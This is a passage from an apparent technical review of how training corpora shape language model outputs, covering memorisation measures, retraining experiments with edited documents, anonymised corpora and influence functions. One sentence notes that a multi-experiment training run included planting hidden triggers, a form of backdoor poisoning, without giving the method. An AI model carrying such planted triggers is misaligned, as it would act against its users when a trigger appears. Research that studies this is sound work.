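This reply is only partly convincing. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, a model may not retain a fact that is in its corpus, and it then has to guess. Some anti-patterns make guessing unavoidable. "Safari was sold to ___" has no true answer in the corpus, but the model had to choose from a fixed list of candidates, so picking a company associated with Safari would be reasonable. (In the paper's example, the model answered "Boeing".) Other anti-patterns do expose a real error, as when one model ignored the word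 "not" and completed "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France".

The study therefore gives some evidence that these models failed to generalise across wordings and relations for subjects they had read about. It does not test subjects or domains missing from the corpus. It also does not compare a skewed corpus with a more even one, so it cannot show that skew caused the failure. BERT and its relatives date from 2018 to 2021, and current models handle negation far better.

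### Counterfactual memorisation

Other researchers have studied a much smaller change to the corpus, the presence or absence of one document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

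Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, with each model trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training set of about 100 models and absent from the other 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document in a collection.

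A press report in capital letters about job discrimination scored 0.65, meaning that models that had seen it predicted its tokens with accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models that had not. A notice about stock options, one of many produced from the same template, scored 0.04. Among documents with near-copies, the score fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Models reproduce repeated text more readily, but the score falls because removing one copy leaves the others in the training data. For the same reason, the score is close to zero for common knowledge such as the fact that Paris is in France. It measures only the effect of a single document, so it doesn't capture the effect of how often a fact appears.

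Training hundreds of large models is infeasible. Averages across models also describe what an architecture tends to memorise, so they can't show what a particular model has memorised.

### Difference-in-differences

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimate counterfactual memorisation from a single training run, using its checkpoints. They score a text by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a score closer to zero is better. The quantity they want is:

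τ(g, c) = average of [score at checkpoint c after training on the text at step g − score at checkpoint c without ever training on it]

The average is over the texts that the model trained on at step g, so nobody can observe the score those texts would have had without that training. A simple estimate uses the score of text that the developers held out of training instead. This works if the training and held-out texts are random samples of the same material. It can fail if, for example, the developers removed duplicates from one set but not the other.

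Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (change in trained text) − (change in held-out text)

Both changes are measured from just before step g to checkpoint c. In an invented example, the log-probability of the trained text rises by 0.5, from −3.0 to −2.5, while that of the held-out text rises by 0.2, from −3.1 to −2.9. The effect of training on the text is therefore 0.3, which makes it about 35% more probable, since e^0.3 is about 1.35. Comparing only the final scores would give 0.4, which is too high because the trained text already scored 0.1 higher before the model trained on it.

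The method needs two assumptions. The first, no anticipation, is that training on a text has no effect before it happens. This is safe for a language model, which cannot learn from a batch it has not reached. The second, parallel trends, is that the trained text would have improved by the same amount as the held-out text if the model had never trained on it. This is weaker than assuming that the two sets are equally difficult, but no data can confirm it because it concerns something that did not happen. It could fail if held-out documents had near-copies later in the training data, because those documents would then improve more than usual and the estimate would be too low. Checking whether the two sets improved by similar amounts before step g is a partial test.

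Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using the versions trained on deduplicated text. They scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, each about 2,000 tokens long, at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They focused on the first pass through the data.

Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer. The 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorisation. In the other models, the effect of a batch levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on it. By the end of the first pass through the data, many batches no longer had a statistically detectable effect, and the most recent batches had the largest. A batch had a larger immediate effect when the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, was higher. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate also overwrites earlier material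 faster, which would explain why the most recent batches had the largest effects. The patterns were similar across sizes, so measurements on a 410-million-parameter model predicted those on the 12-billion-parameter model well.

These results show that the order of the corpus, as well as its contents, affects outputs. They provide very little evidence about transfer, because the score always concerns text the model trained on. In the invented example, performance on held-out text improved by 0.2. That is the part that reflects generalisation, since the model had never seen the text, but difference-in-differences subtracts it. τ therefore does not show how well a model generalises, whether it memorises a lot or a little.

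### Random splits and cutoffs

Later studies have looked for parts of the training process that assign text to treatment at random or nearly so, which reduces the need to measure confounders. In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the Pile's training and test sets without adjustment, because the Pile's creators had divided documents between them at random. The creators had also repeated some sources they considered high in quality, so for Wikipedia the comparison is between articles that appear up to three times in the training data and articles that were left out.

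For each of the Pile's 22 sources, Wei and colleagues compared up to 1,000 documents from the training set with up to 1,000 from outside it, using a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Whether a document was in the training set affected how well the model predicted it much less than which source it came from. This fits the finding that many batches leave no detectable trace by the end of the first pass. Composition can still have a large effect, because thousands of documents can matter together even if each one has almost no effect. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document relevant to a common fact, accuracy on that fact fell a lot.

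*The Model's Language Matters* (2025) reports a similar pattern for counterfactual memorisation in English, French, Spanish and Italian. Most texts scored close to zero in all four languages, and 5% to 8% of the English and Italian ones showed measurable memorisation.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a model's output changes when a piece of a word is added to the vocabulary of its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokeniser ranks candidate pieces and admits those above a cutoff, for example the first 32,000. Pieces just above and just below the cutoff are very similar, so a jump in the model's behaviour there is probably an effect of admission. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Admission raised the probability of a piece's characters by up to 17 times in small models and by about 2.7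 times in models with 850 million parameters. This is an effect of how developers split the text, since the corpus stays the same. Developers also use cutoffs to filter documents by quality score, so the same design could in principle estimate the effect of admitting documents near that cutoff.

### Items that share one model

All of these methods treat facts, documents or words as separate cases, like patients in a medical trial. They assume no interference, meaning that treating one case does not change the outcome of another. But training on one item changes parameters that the model also uses for the others. König and colleagues examine the co-occurrence study and both studies by Lesci's group, and judge that these shared parameters make the assumption questionable in all such designs. They add that researchers have discussed interference much less than confounding.

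The available evidence suggests that interference is small between unrelated texts and can be large between similar ones. Zhang and colleagues measured it by checking how the presence of one training document changed accuracy on a held-out document. For most held-out documents, no single training document had a noticeable effect. When the held-out document was the same news article from a slightly different web address, the effect was 38 points, as large as the effect on the training document itself. For two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game, it was about 7 points.

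*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) found little interference between unrelated material. It ran ten experiments in a single training run, changing 1.8% of the data. The experiments included adding facts about invented entities, adding mathematics problems and planting hidden triggers. A separate test found negligible interactions between the experiments, and five of them reproduced results that earlier researchers had obtained in separate runs. This is only mildly reassuring for the co-occurrence study, because two facts about the same person are much more closely related than these experiments were.

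Interference from other training text also seems to depend on how often a sequence is repeated. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) simulated training updates at saved checkpoints of Pythia models. Updates from other training text tended to undo the memorisation of sequences that occur more than five times in the corpus, but on average had almost no effect on memorised sequences that occur five times or fewer. The sample was small, with 32 sequences of each kind. The result suggests that interference is less of a problem for Lesci and colleagues, who used text without duplicates, than for a study of frequent pairs of names.

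The assumption of no interference also means these methods cannot test transfer. When a model learns from one text and does better on a different one, it has generalised, but in these designs that improvement counts as interference, which the analysis assumes does not happen.

Elazar and colleagues estimate what would happen if one pair of names lost its top position and everything else stayed the same. This limits what a developer can conclude, because evening out a corpus changes thousands of pairs at once, and the effects could reinforce or cancel one another. Researchers can instead change the frequencies directly, as *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) does with a short period of continued training, or treat the proportions of whole sources as the cause, as Frauen and colleagues suggest.

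## Experiments that edit training documents and retrain

Researchers who edit training documents and then retrain don't have to identify every confounder. However, the conclusions they can draw are limited by which documents they edit, what they replace them with and how much of the training they repeat.

### Replaying a stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues set out a general procedure and tried it on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It requires the training documents in their original order and the model's checkpoints, which are copies saved part-way through training. The steps are:

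1. Select test items that show the behaviour of interest, such as facts that the model has just learned.
2. Search the documents between two checkpoints for those that seem relevant to the items.
3. Alter or replace those documents and leave the rest alone.
4. Start from the earlier checkpoint and train on the edited text, with the same settings and the same order of documents.
5. Compare the result with a model retrained on the original text, both on the selected items and on a control group of other items.

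The control group is a check for general damage, because an edit that made the model worse overall would also lower accuracy on the control items.

In the studies of knowledge, Nadkarni and colleagues counted an item as learned at a checkpoint if the model first answered it correctly there and kept doing so until step 10,000 for the smaller model or step 30,000 for the larger one. A step is one update of the model's parameters. The smaller model had learned at least 80% of its eventual total by step 4,000, and the larger model by step 3,000, so the researchers replayed stretches of training from this early period, each lasting 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. The smaller model's 500 steps cover about a billion tokens, out of about 4 trillion in its full training run.

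### Facts and co-occurrence

The first study tested the model on 12 kinds of fact, such as capitals, manufacturers and citizenship, by having it pick the right answer from a list. To suppress learning of a target fact, Nadkarni and colleagues removed every document that contained both names in the fact and substituted an unrelated document from the next stretch of training, nearly always of exactly the same length. A broader version replaced every document that contained either name. They ran each condition five times.

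| Model and steps replayed | Facts targeted | Documents replaced (both names) | Documents replaced (either name) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, steps 1,500–2,000 | 116–121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B, steps 2,500–3,000 | 362–367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B, steps 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B, steps 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

Removing the co-occurrences lowered accuracy on the target facts in all four cases, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact. Removing every mention of either name prevented learning completely. Accuracy on the control items barely changed.

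Co-occurrence is therefore a cause of fact learning in these models, but not the only one. If the models had learned the facts purely from co-occurrences in the latest stretch, accuracy would have fallen to the baseline. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several other ways the models could have learned them, including from co-occurrences in earlier text and from chains of documents that link the two names through a third. Earlier text seems likely to matter a lot, because the smaller model had already trained on three to five billion tokens when each replay began and may have needed only a few more documents to get some facts right. The experiment measures the effect of those last documents, so it probably understates what co-occurrences contribute over the whole of training.

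They also tried the reverse, moving documents with co-occurrences forward from the next stretch so that the model trained on them earlier. Accuracy rose on facts that the model would otherwise have learned one checkpoint later, but did not reach 100%.

The harsher edit is harder to interpret because it replaced between 28% and 53% of the tokens, compared with 1.0% to 8.5% for the co-occurrence edit. Removing every document that mentions France removes a lot of text on geography and politics, and also makes "France" a less familiar answer. The model could then rank France lower regardless of what it had learned about the fact being tested. The steady control scores are evidence against general damage, but the control items are not closely matched to the test items. Most are facts the model had learned earlier or had not yet learned, and a fact it has only just learned is probably easier to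 disturb. Facts learned at the same checkpoint, with their documents left in place, would have made a better control.

Replacing a document also adds new text, which could have its own effect. Nadkarni and colleagues checked this by using replacements that stated the same kind of relation about other names, for example replacing a document about one country's capital with one about another's. The effect was similar to that of random replacements, so losing the specific pair mattered more than losing text about capitals in general, and training on other capitals did little to make up for it.

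### Recall without a matching sentence

Earlier training text is not a problem when researchers count co-occurrences over a model's whole corpus. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models of four different architectures from scratch on English Wikipedia. For each fact in a multiple-choice test, they counted the sentences that contained both names. They did not edit anything, so this is a correlational study, but it gives an estimate of how often models answer correctly when the two names never share a sentence. They fitted this curve:

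P(correct) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ ÷ (1 + n)^α)

Here n is the number of matching sentences, L₀ is the share of errors that no amount of text would fix, and α describes how quickly each model improves as n grows. The best fit had L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88. With no matching sentences, the probability of a correct answer is therefore 1 − 0.88, or 12%. For the model with the highest α (0.120), this probability rises to 34% with ten matching sentences.

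Christoph and colleagues offer three explanations for the 12%. Their program may have missed some relevant sentences, the models may have inferred the answer from other facts, or they may have made educated guesses. Some answers may also be right by chance, since the test is multiple choice. Only inferring the answer from other facts would be generalisation in a strong sense, and the study cannot separate it from the other explanations. The 12% is also rough, because the curve fits poorly at high frequencies. For the same model, the curve gives 78% at 100,000 sentences, but the model got 85% right on facts with 1,024 or more sentences.

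Researchers can directly test what co-occurrence counts miss by deleting the matching sentences and seeing what the model can still learn. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this with a second language in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English and code, and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with five possible answers for each. The wrong answers were deliberately close to the right one, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

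| Persian text used | Reduction in Persian tokens | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 26.0% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Without a random selection of other sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |

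The random deletions had almost no effect, so the loss of 8% of the text does not explain the fall to 32.4%. Deleting only the sentences with both names left some evidence behind. The model trained without those sentences still got 30.1% right in Persian among the facts it got wrong in English, which are unlikely to have carried over from English. Deleting every mention of the subject lowered this to 24.4%, about the same as for the model with no Persian training. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model had learned connections between names in different sentences of the same document. Nadkarni and colleagues avoided this problem by matching whole documents, but their method still misses connections between documents.

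The neutral sentences kept the subject's name in the corpus but gave no relevant facts about it. The model trained on them was less accurate than the one trained with plain deletion, which suggests that replacement text can itself do harm. Oji and colleagues propose that the repeated sentences gave the model a shallow, Persian-only representation of the name, which weakened what it had learned in English. The difference is 22 questions out of 500, and each condition had only one model, so it may also be noise.

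This experiment also tests transfer from English to Persian. With every Persian mention of a subject removed, a model that knows a fact about the subject should mostly have learned it in English. Of the facts the model got right in English, it also got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 27.5% for the model with no Persian training. Some knowledge therefore transferred, but most did not.

The amount of transfer varied with how often the English corpus mentions a subject. Accuracy was close to the level without Persian training for subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times, and 46% to 51% for those mentioned between 100,000 and 10 million times. This is some of the more direct evidence that skew in a corpus limits transfer, but it is only a correlation, because Oji and colleagues edited the Persian text and not the English. The model was also small, and English and Persian share no script,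 which may make transfer unusually difficult.

### Training without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change. Throughout the corpus, they used a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, leaving dates and numbers in place. A placeholder referred to the same thing within a document but not across documents, so the model could follow a story about a person without connecting it to anything else written about them. At each of several model sizes, they trained one model on the original text and one on the anonymised text. The table gives accuracy for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters, after 20 billion tokens of training.

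| Test | Original text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts), without supporting text | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| SQuAD (reading questions), without supporting text | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| LAMA, with supporting text | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD, with supporting text | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 43.1% | 48.3% |

At face value, training on the anonymised corpus removed nearly all of the model's recall of facts and slightly improved its ability to use text it had never seen. If so, composition clearly changed outputs without limiting transfer. Random masking, shuffled names and other kinds of corruption helped only marginally, so the benefit does not seem to come from making training harder in general.

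However, the two models did not receive the same questions. The procedure anonymises the test as well as the corpus, so a question about where Dante was born becomes a question about where PERSON1 was born. Nobody could answer that without supporting text, so recall would collapse even if the model had learned about Dante. (The program missed 10% to 13% of the names in the corpus, so some of that knowledge may have survived.) Placeholders could also make reading questions easier, because the answer is often one of a few conspicuous tokens in the passage. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on each test's own training questions before measuring it. The results are good evidence that a model can learn to read without learning facts about named things, but they don't establish that training on anonymised text makes it better at reading ordinary text.

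### Pronouns and professions

Nadkarni and colleagues made their smallest edits in a study of gender bias. They used WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs with sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun's gender, and the model has to say which profession the pronoun refers to. They selected pairs that the model got right when the pronoun matched the profession's stereotype and wrong when it did not. They took the stereotypes from United States employment statistics.

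They then found the training documents that mentioned the professions concerned. For mostly male professions, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, and in a separate experiment they changed feminine pronouns to masculine ones for mostly female professions. They did not check whether a pronoun referred to the person with that profession. The edits affected 4.5% to 12.1% of documents, but only 0.4% to 0.7% of tokens.

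The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences narrowed in both models and for both sets of professions. The smaller model had the larger gap and the larger reduction. An earlier experiment on the Pythia models found a similar effect late in training.

Swapping a pronoun leaves a document's length, subject and almost all of its words unchanged, so the replacement text is much less of a problem here than in the study of facts. The test sentences were also meant to be new to the model, although the professions in them were familiar. If they were new, the skew in pronouns in ordinary documents affected how the model interpreted sentences it had not seen. The samples were small, however, with 29 pairs in one experiment and 18 in the other for the larger model. Nadkarni and colleagues measured the gap at the end of the edited stretch of training, so the study doesn't show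 whether the change would survive further training on ordinary text.

### Exam questions and the search for relevant documents

In their third study, Nadkarni and colleagues used questions from MMLU and two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ. Many exam questions have no pair of names to search for, so the researchers searched the corpus with two standard methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, giving more weight to unusual words. Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses trained models to turn both texts into lists of numbers, then compares the lists. For each question, the researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-ranking documents with low-ranking ones. The table gives accuracy on the selected questions, averaged over three runs.

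| Model | Test | Original text | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B | OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B | SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B | MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B | SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

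Accuracy fell in every case but stayed well above the baseline, as it had for facts. In exploratory tests, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made little difference. Moving the documents BM25 selected to an earlier stretch of training raised accuracy by 7.5 to 47.5 points on questions the model had not yet learned.

Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge a sample of the documents they had removed. For each question, it judged the 20 highest-ranking documents, or 20 random ones where the team had matched documents by co-occurrence. Depending on the test and the search method, 10% to 61% of these contained enough information to answer the question, and 40% to 92% were on the same topic. A researcher who judged a smaller sample agreed with GPT-5 only moderately often. BM25 found more relevant documents than DPR, which fits its larger effect on accuracy.

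The edits therefore removed a good deal of related text that didn't state the answer, and probably left in some text that did. Removing the related text makes it unclear whether the model lacked the answer or the background to it. Leaving in text that states the answer makes the effect of removing all the relevant text look smaller than it is.

### Ten experiments in one run

Researchers can avoid searching for relevant documents by adding invented material, which the rest of the corpus cannot contain. Bordt and Pawelczyk did this in several of the ten experiments they ran at the same time. They trained their main model, a 1B OLMo 2 model, from scratch on 210 billion tokens, of which they altered 3.7 billion. They compared it with an OLMo 2 model that had the same starting parameters and document order but none of the alterations. Training took 15 days on one machine with eight GPUs.

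In one experiment, researchers added exam questions and their correct answers to the pretraining corpus. They inserted 8,000 questions four times each and other groups 12, 36 or 144 times, and held out another 10,000. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point on the questions inserted four times and by 19 points on those inserted 144 times. These gains did not extend to the held-out questions. The altered model answered 55.15% of them correctly and the unaltered model 55.51%, even though the altered model had trained on 17,000 other questions from the same exams.

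Another experiment did find some transfer. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training text with 500,000 invented arithmetic problems and worked solutions of at most ten steps, then tested the model on new problems with up to 12.

| Steps needed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the problems in training | 99.6% | 51.5% | 9.1% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Without them | 39.2% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
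| Chance | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The model's accuracy on problems with 11 or 12 steps was slightly but reliably better than chance, with about 8,000 test problems of each length. Bordt and Pawelczyk also show an 11-step problem that the model solved without a wasted step. Accuracy had already fallen to 9.1% at ten steps and did not drop suddenly beyond that, so the model's difficulty with longer problems seems to come more from their length than from their absence in training. A smaller version with 179 million parameters did poorly even on the simplest problems, and a larger one with 2.7 billion did better than the main model.

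A third experiment measured how much text it takes to teach a model a new fact. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested the model on four invented documents and used the results to adjust the number of paraphrases of them in the next batch of training text. By the end of training, the paraphrases made up 0.012% of the corpus and the model answered 25% of questions about the documents correctly.

To check whether the experiments interacted, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a saved OLMo 2 model for 100 more steps, with data for one experiment making up about 1% of the text. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments, and repeated this for each experiment in turn. The same test did find interactions between standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, possibly because the two contain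 similar questions.

Such a short test could miss effects that build up slowly. It was also unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, in which Bordt and Pawelczyk removed passages from the corpus, because the saved model had already trained on similar text. In that experiment, the model completed 74.4% of the removed passages word for word, although it had never seen them in exactly that form. A model can evidently reconstruct many deleted passages from the text that remains.

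Interactions are more of a concern in the fact study by Nadkarni and colleagues, who removed the documents for all the target facts at once. Many of these facts are about the same countries and companies, so documents removed for one fact may have helped the model learn another. The results measure the effect of the whole edit on all the facts together, and the effect of removing each fact's own documents can't be separated out.

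### Variation between identical runs

Training the same model twice on the same text does not give exactly the same result. Nadkarni and colleagues kept the starting parameters and document order fixed and still saw differences, which they attribute to the way training divides the work among many processors. These differences matter more than usual in their design because they chose items at the moment when the model's answer changed, and some of those changes were luck. The original model had correctly answered every exam question selected for the removal experiments at that checkpoint, yet models retrained on the original text got only 78% to 90% of them right. Comparing an edited model with the original one would therefore show a drop of 10 to 22 points even if the edits had no effect.

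Nadkarni and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the retrained models for comparison, but a few of their smaller effects are not much larger than the variation between runs. For the 1B model on MMLU, replacing the documents that DPR selected lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points across the three runs.

Variation is larger when the starting parameters and the order of the text also differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined ten training runs of Pythia models on the Pile at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard tests was very similar across the runs of each size, except for two runs of the largest model in which training had become unstable.

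The runs often reached these similar scores by getting different questions right. van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between two runs with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a model uses each of four possible answers equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two runs trained on the same documents give the same answer to only 62.5% of questions. A researcher who retrains a model once and finds that it no longer knows a particular fact has therefore learned very little about why. An average over hundreds of items is much more reliable.

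Measures of gender bias varied a lot between runs, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to small or poorly written tests than to real differences in bias. This is a reason for caution about the pronoun experiment, which used 18 to 91 pairs of sentences and three runs per condition. Noise is also a problem for studies that train only one model per version of the corpus. It could explain a difference of four or five points, but it could not plausibly explain a fall in recall from 33.8% to 3.7%.

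## Influence scores, and retraining without the sentences they select

Nadkarni and colleagues chose which training documents to edit by matching names and searching for shared words, but both methods miss text that helps the model in less obvious ways. Influence functions estimate the effect of giving one training example less weight, so researchers can use them to rank every sentence in a corpus without deciding in advance what relevant text looks like. But these functions rely on assumptions that don't hold for language models, so recent studies have checked the rankings by retraining the models.

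### From leave-one-out retraining to a formula

Take a training sentence z and a test sentence q, which researchers call the query. The leave-one-out effect of z on q is:

effect = loss on q after training without z − loss on q after training with z

The loss is the penalty for poor predictions, so a positive effect means that z helped the model predict q. Measuring this for every sentence would take one training run per sentence, and a corpus can have hundreds of millions of them. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of just 50 training passages on GPT2-small, a model from 2019, because it repeated every removal with 50 random seeds. The full training set had only 1,024 passages.

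Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula in steps that amount to the following:

1. Give z an adjustable extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss over all n sentences plus ε times the loss on z. Ordinary training has ε = 0, and setting ε to −1/n leaves z out.
2. Assume that training ends at a minimum, where the slope of this total is zero. A small change in ε moves the minimum. How far it moves depends on how strongly z pulls on the parameters and how sharply the training loss curves around the minimum.
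3. Multiply the movement per unit of ε by −1/n, which estimates how far the parameters would move if training left out z.
4. Multiply that movement by the slope of the loss on q, which estimates how much the loss on q would change.

The result is:

influence of z on q = (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. ∇L(q) is the same list for the query, and the ᵀ means that the formula multiplies it entry by entry with what follows and adds up the products. H is the Hessian, a square table that records how quickly the slope of the average training loss changes in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the gradient on z into a movement of the parameters. If the loss curves sharply in some direction, leaving out z moves the parameters very little in that direction, because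 a larger move would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus.

In an invented model with one parameter and 100 training sentences, the gradient is 4 for z and 3 for q, and the curvature is 2. Leaving out z would move the parameter by 4 ÷ 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02, which would raise the loss on q by 3 × 0.02 = 0.06.

### Three approximations

A real Hessian is far too large to compute. The smaller of the two architectures that Sindlinger and colleagues trained has about 125 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries. They tested three ways to avoid computing it. All three first compress the gradients with random projections, which shorten each gradient while roughly preserving how similar any two are.

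| Method | What it uses in place of the Hessian | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | Nothing. It ignores curvature and compares the two gradients directly | None |
| TrackStar | A table of how the entries of the compressed gradients vary together, averaged over training sentences and queries | One pass over the training text |
| K-FAC | An estimate of the curvature within each layer, built from two small tables | One pass, with more computation |

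TrackStar also gives less weight to directions that dominate the queries' gradients, since these carry little information about any particular query. K-FAC saves space by treating each layer separately and assuming that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC approximates it with two tables, 768 × 768 and 3,072 × 3,072, which have about 10 million entries in total. A variant called EK-FAC corrects some of the approximation error with another pass over the text.

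In this study, all three methods also rescale the gradients to the same length, so a few sentences with very large gradients don't dominate. The score then measures how closely two adjusted gradients point in the same direction. It can rank sentences, but it no longer estimates the size of the leave-one-out effect.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Developers usually stop training before that point, and a neural network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or its inverse may give misleading results. K-FAC avoids this by replacing the Hessian with a substitute that has no downward curvature, and by adding a small constant to the curvature, a step called damping.

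These repairs change what the score measures. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interpret it as how an already trained model would respond if a sentence were given more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining would do.

Leave-one-out effects are also a questionable target, because the effect of one sentence among millions is usually much smaller than the chance variation between identical runs, and it is close to zero if the sentence has many near-copies. *LoRIF* reduced the chance variation by averaging over its 50 seeds. The influence scores from one method, LoGRA, then had an average correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects, which is clearly above zero but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

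Researchers more often check whether the scores rank known supporting examples first, and the results conflict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, the word-matching search method, beats gradient-based methods on some of these tests and loses to them on others. These tests also assume that the model learned from the examples that people consider relevant.

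### A test with a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues tested that assumption by retraining. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property. Using only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, they checked whether the highest-ranked training sentences had the property. They mainly ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect counterpart, which should cancel out whatever the two test sentences have in common.

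They trained models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. The table shows results at the largest size for four grammatical constructions. The first two columns of figures give accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence, where chance is 50%. The last three give the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the construction.

| Correct and incorrect example | Full corpus | Filtered corpus | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
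|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself" / "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There are few cars" / "all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, but was not consistently better than BM25, a word search. For the first construction, all of BM25's top ten sentences contained a reflexive such as "himself", and on the last it matched K-FAC. The reflexive result is not very surprising, because the two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in that word, and Sindlinger and colleagues had also identified the reflexive sentences by matching words.

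Many of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked highly were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it shows that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. A low figure in the table may therefore mean that the property was too narrow rather than that the method failed. But people can find some connection between almost any two sentences once a method has put them together. Removing the partly relevant sentences and retraining would be a better check, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not do this.

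The selection of test items is also noisy. For the reflexives, the full model was right and the filtered model wrong on 354 of 1,000 items, but the reverse happened on 103. There was only one run per model, and the two models saw their text in different orders. Some of the 354 differences are therefore probably due to chance, and there is no reason to expect the influence scores to trace those back to the deleted sentences.

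Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names that appeared together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. For each learned fact, they then deleted every sentence they could find that contained both names. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. This removed 1.2% of the corpus.

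Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model still correctly answered 398 of the 659 facts the full model had learned. Some of the deleted facts may have survived in wordings the program missed, and the model may have guessed others from the remaining text. Deletion can even help, because removing text about Warsaw makes the model less likely to choose it over Prague when asked for the Czech capital.

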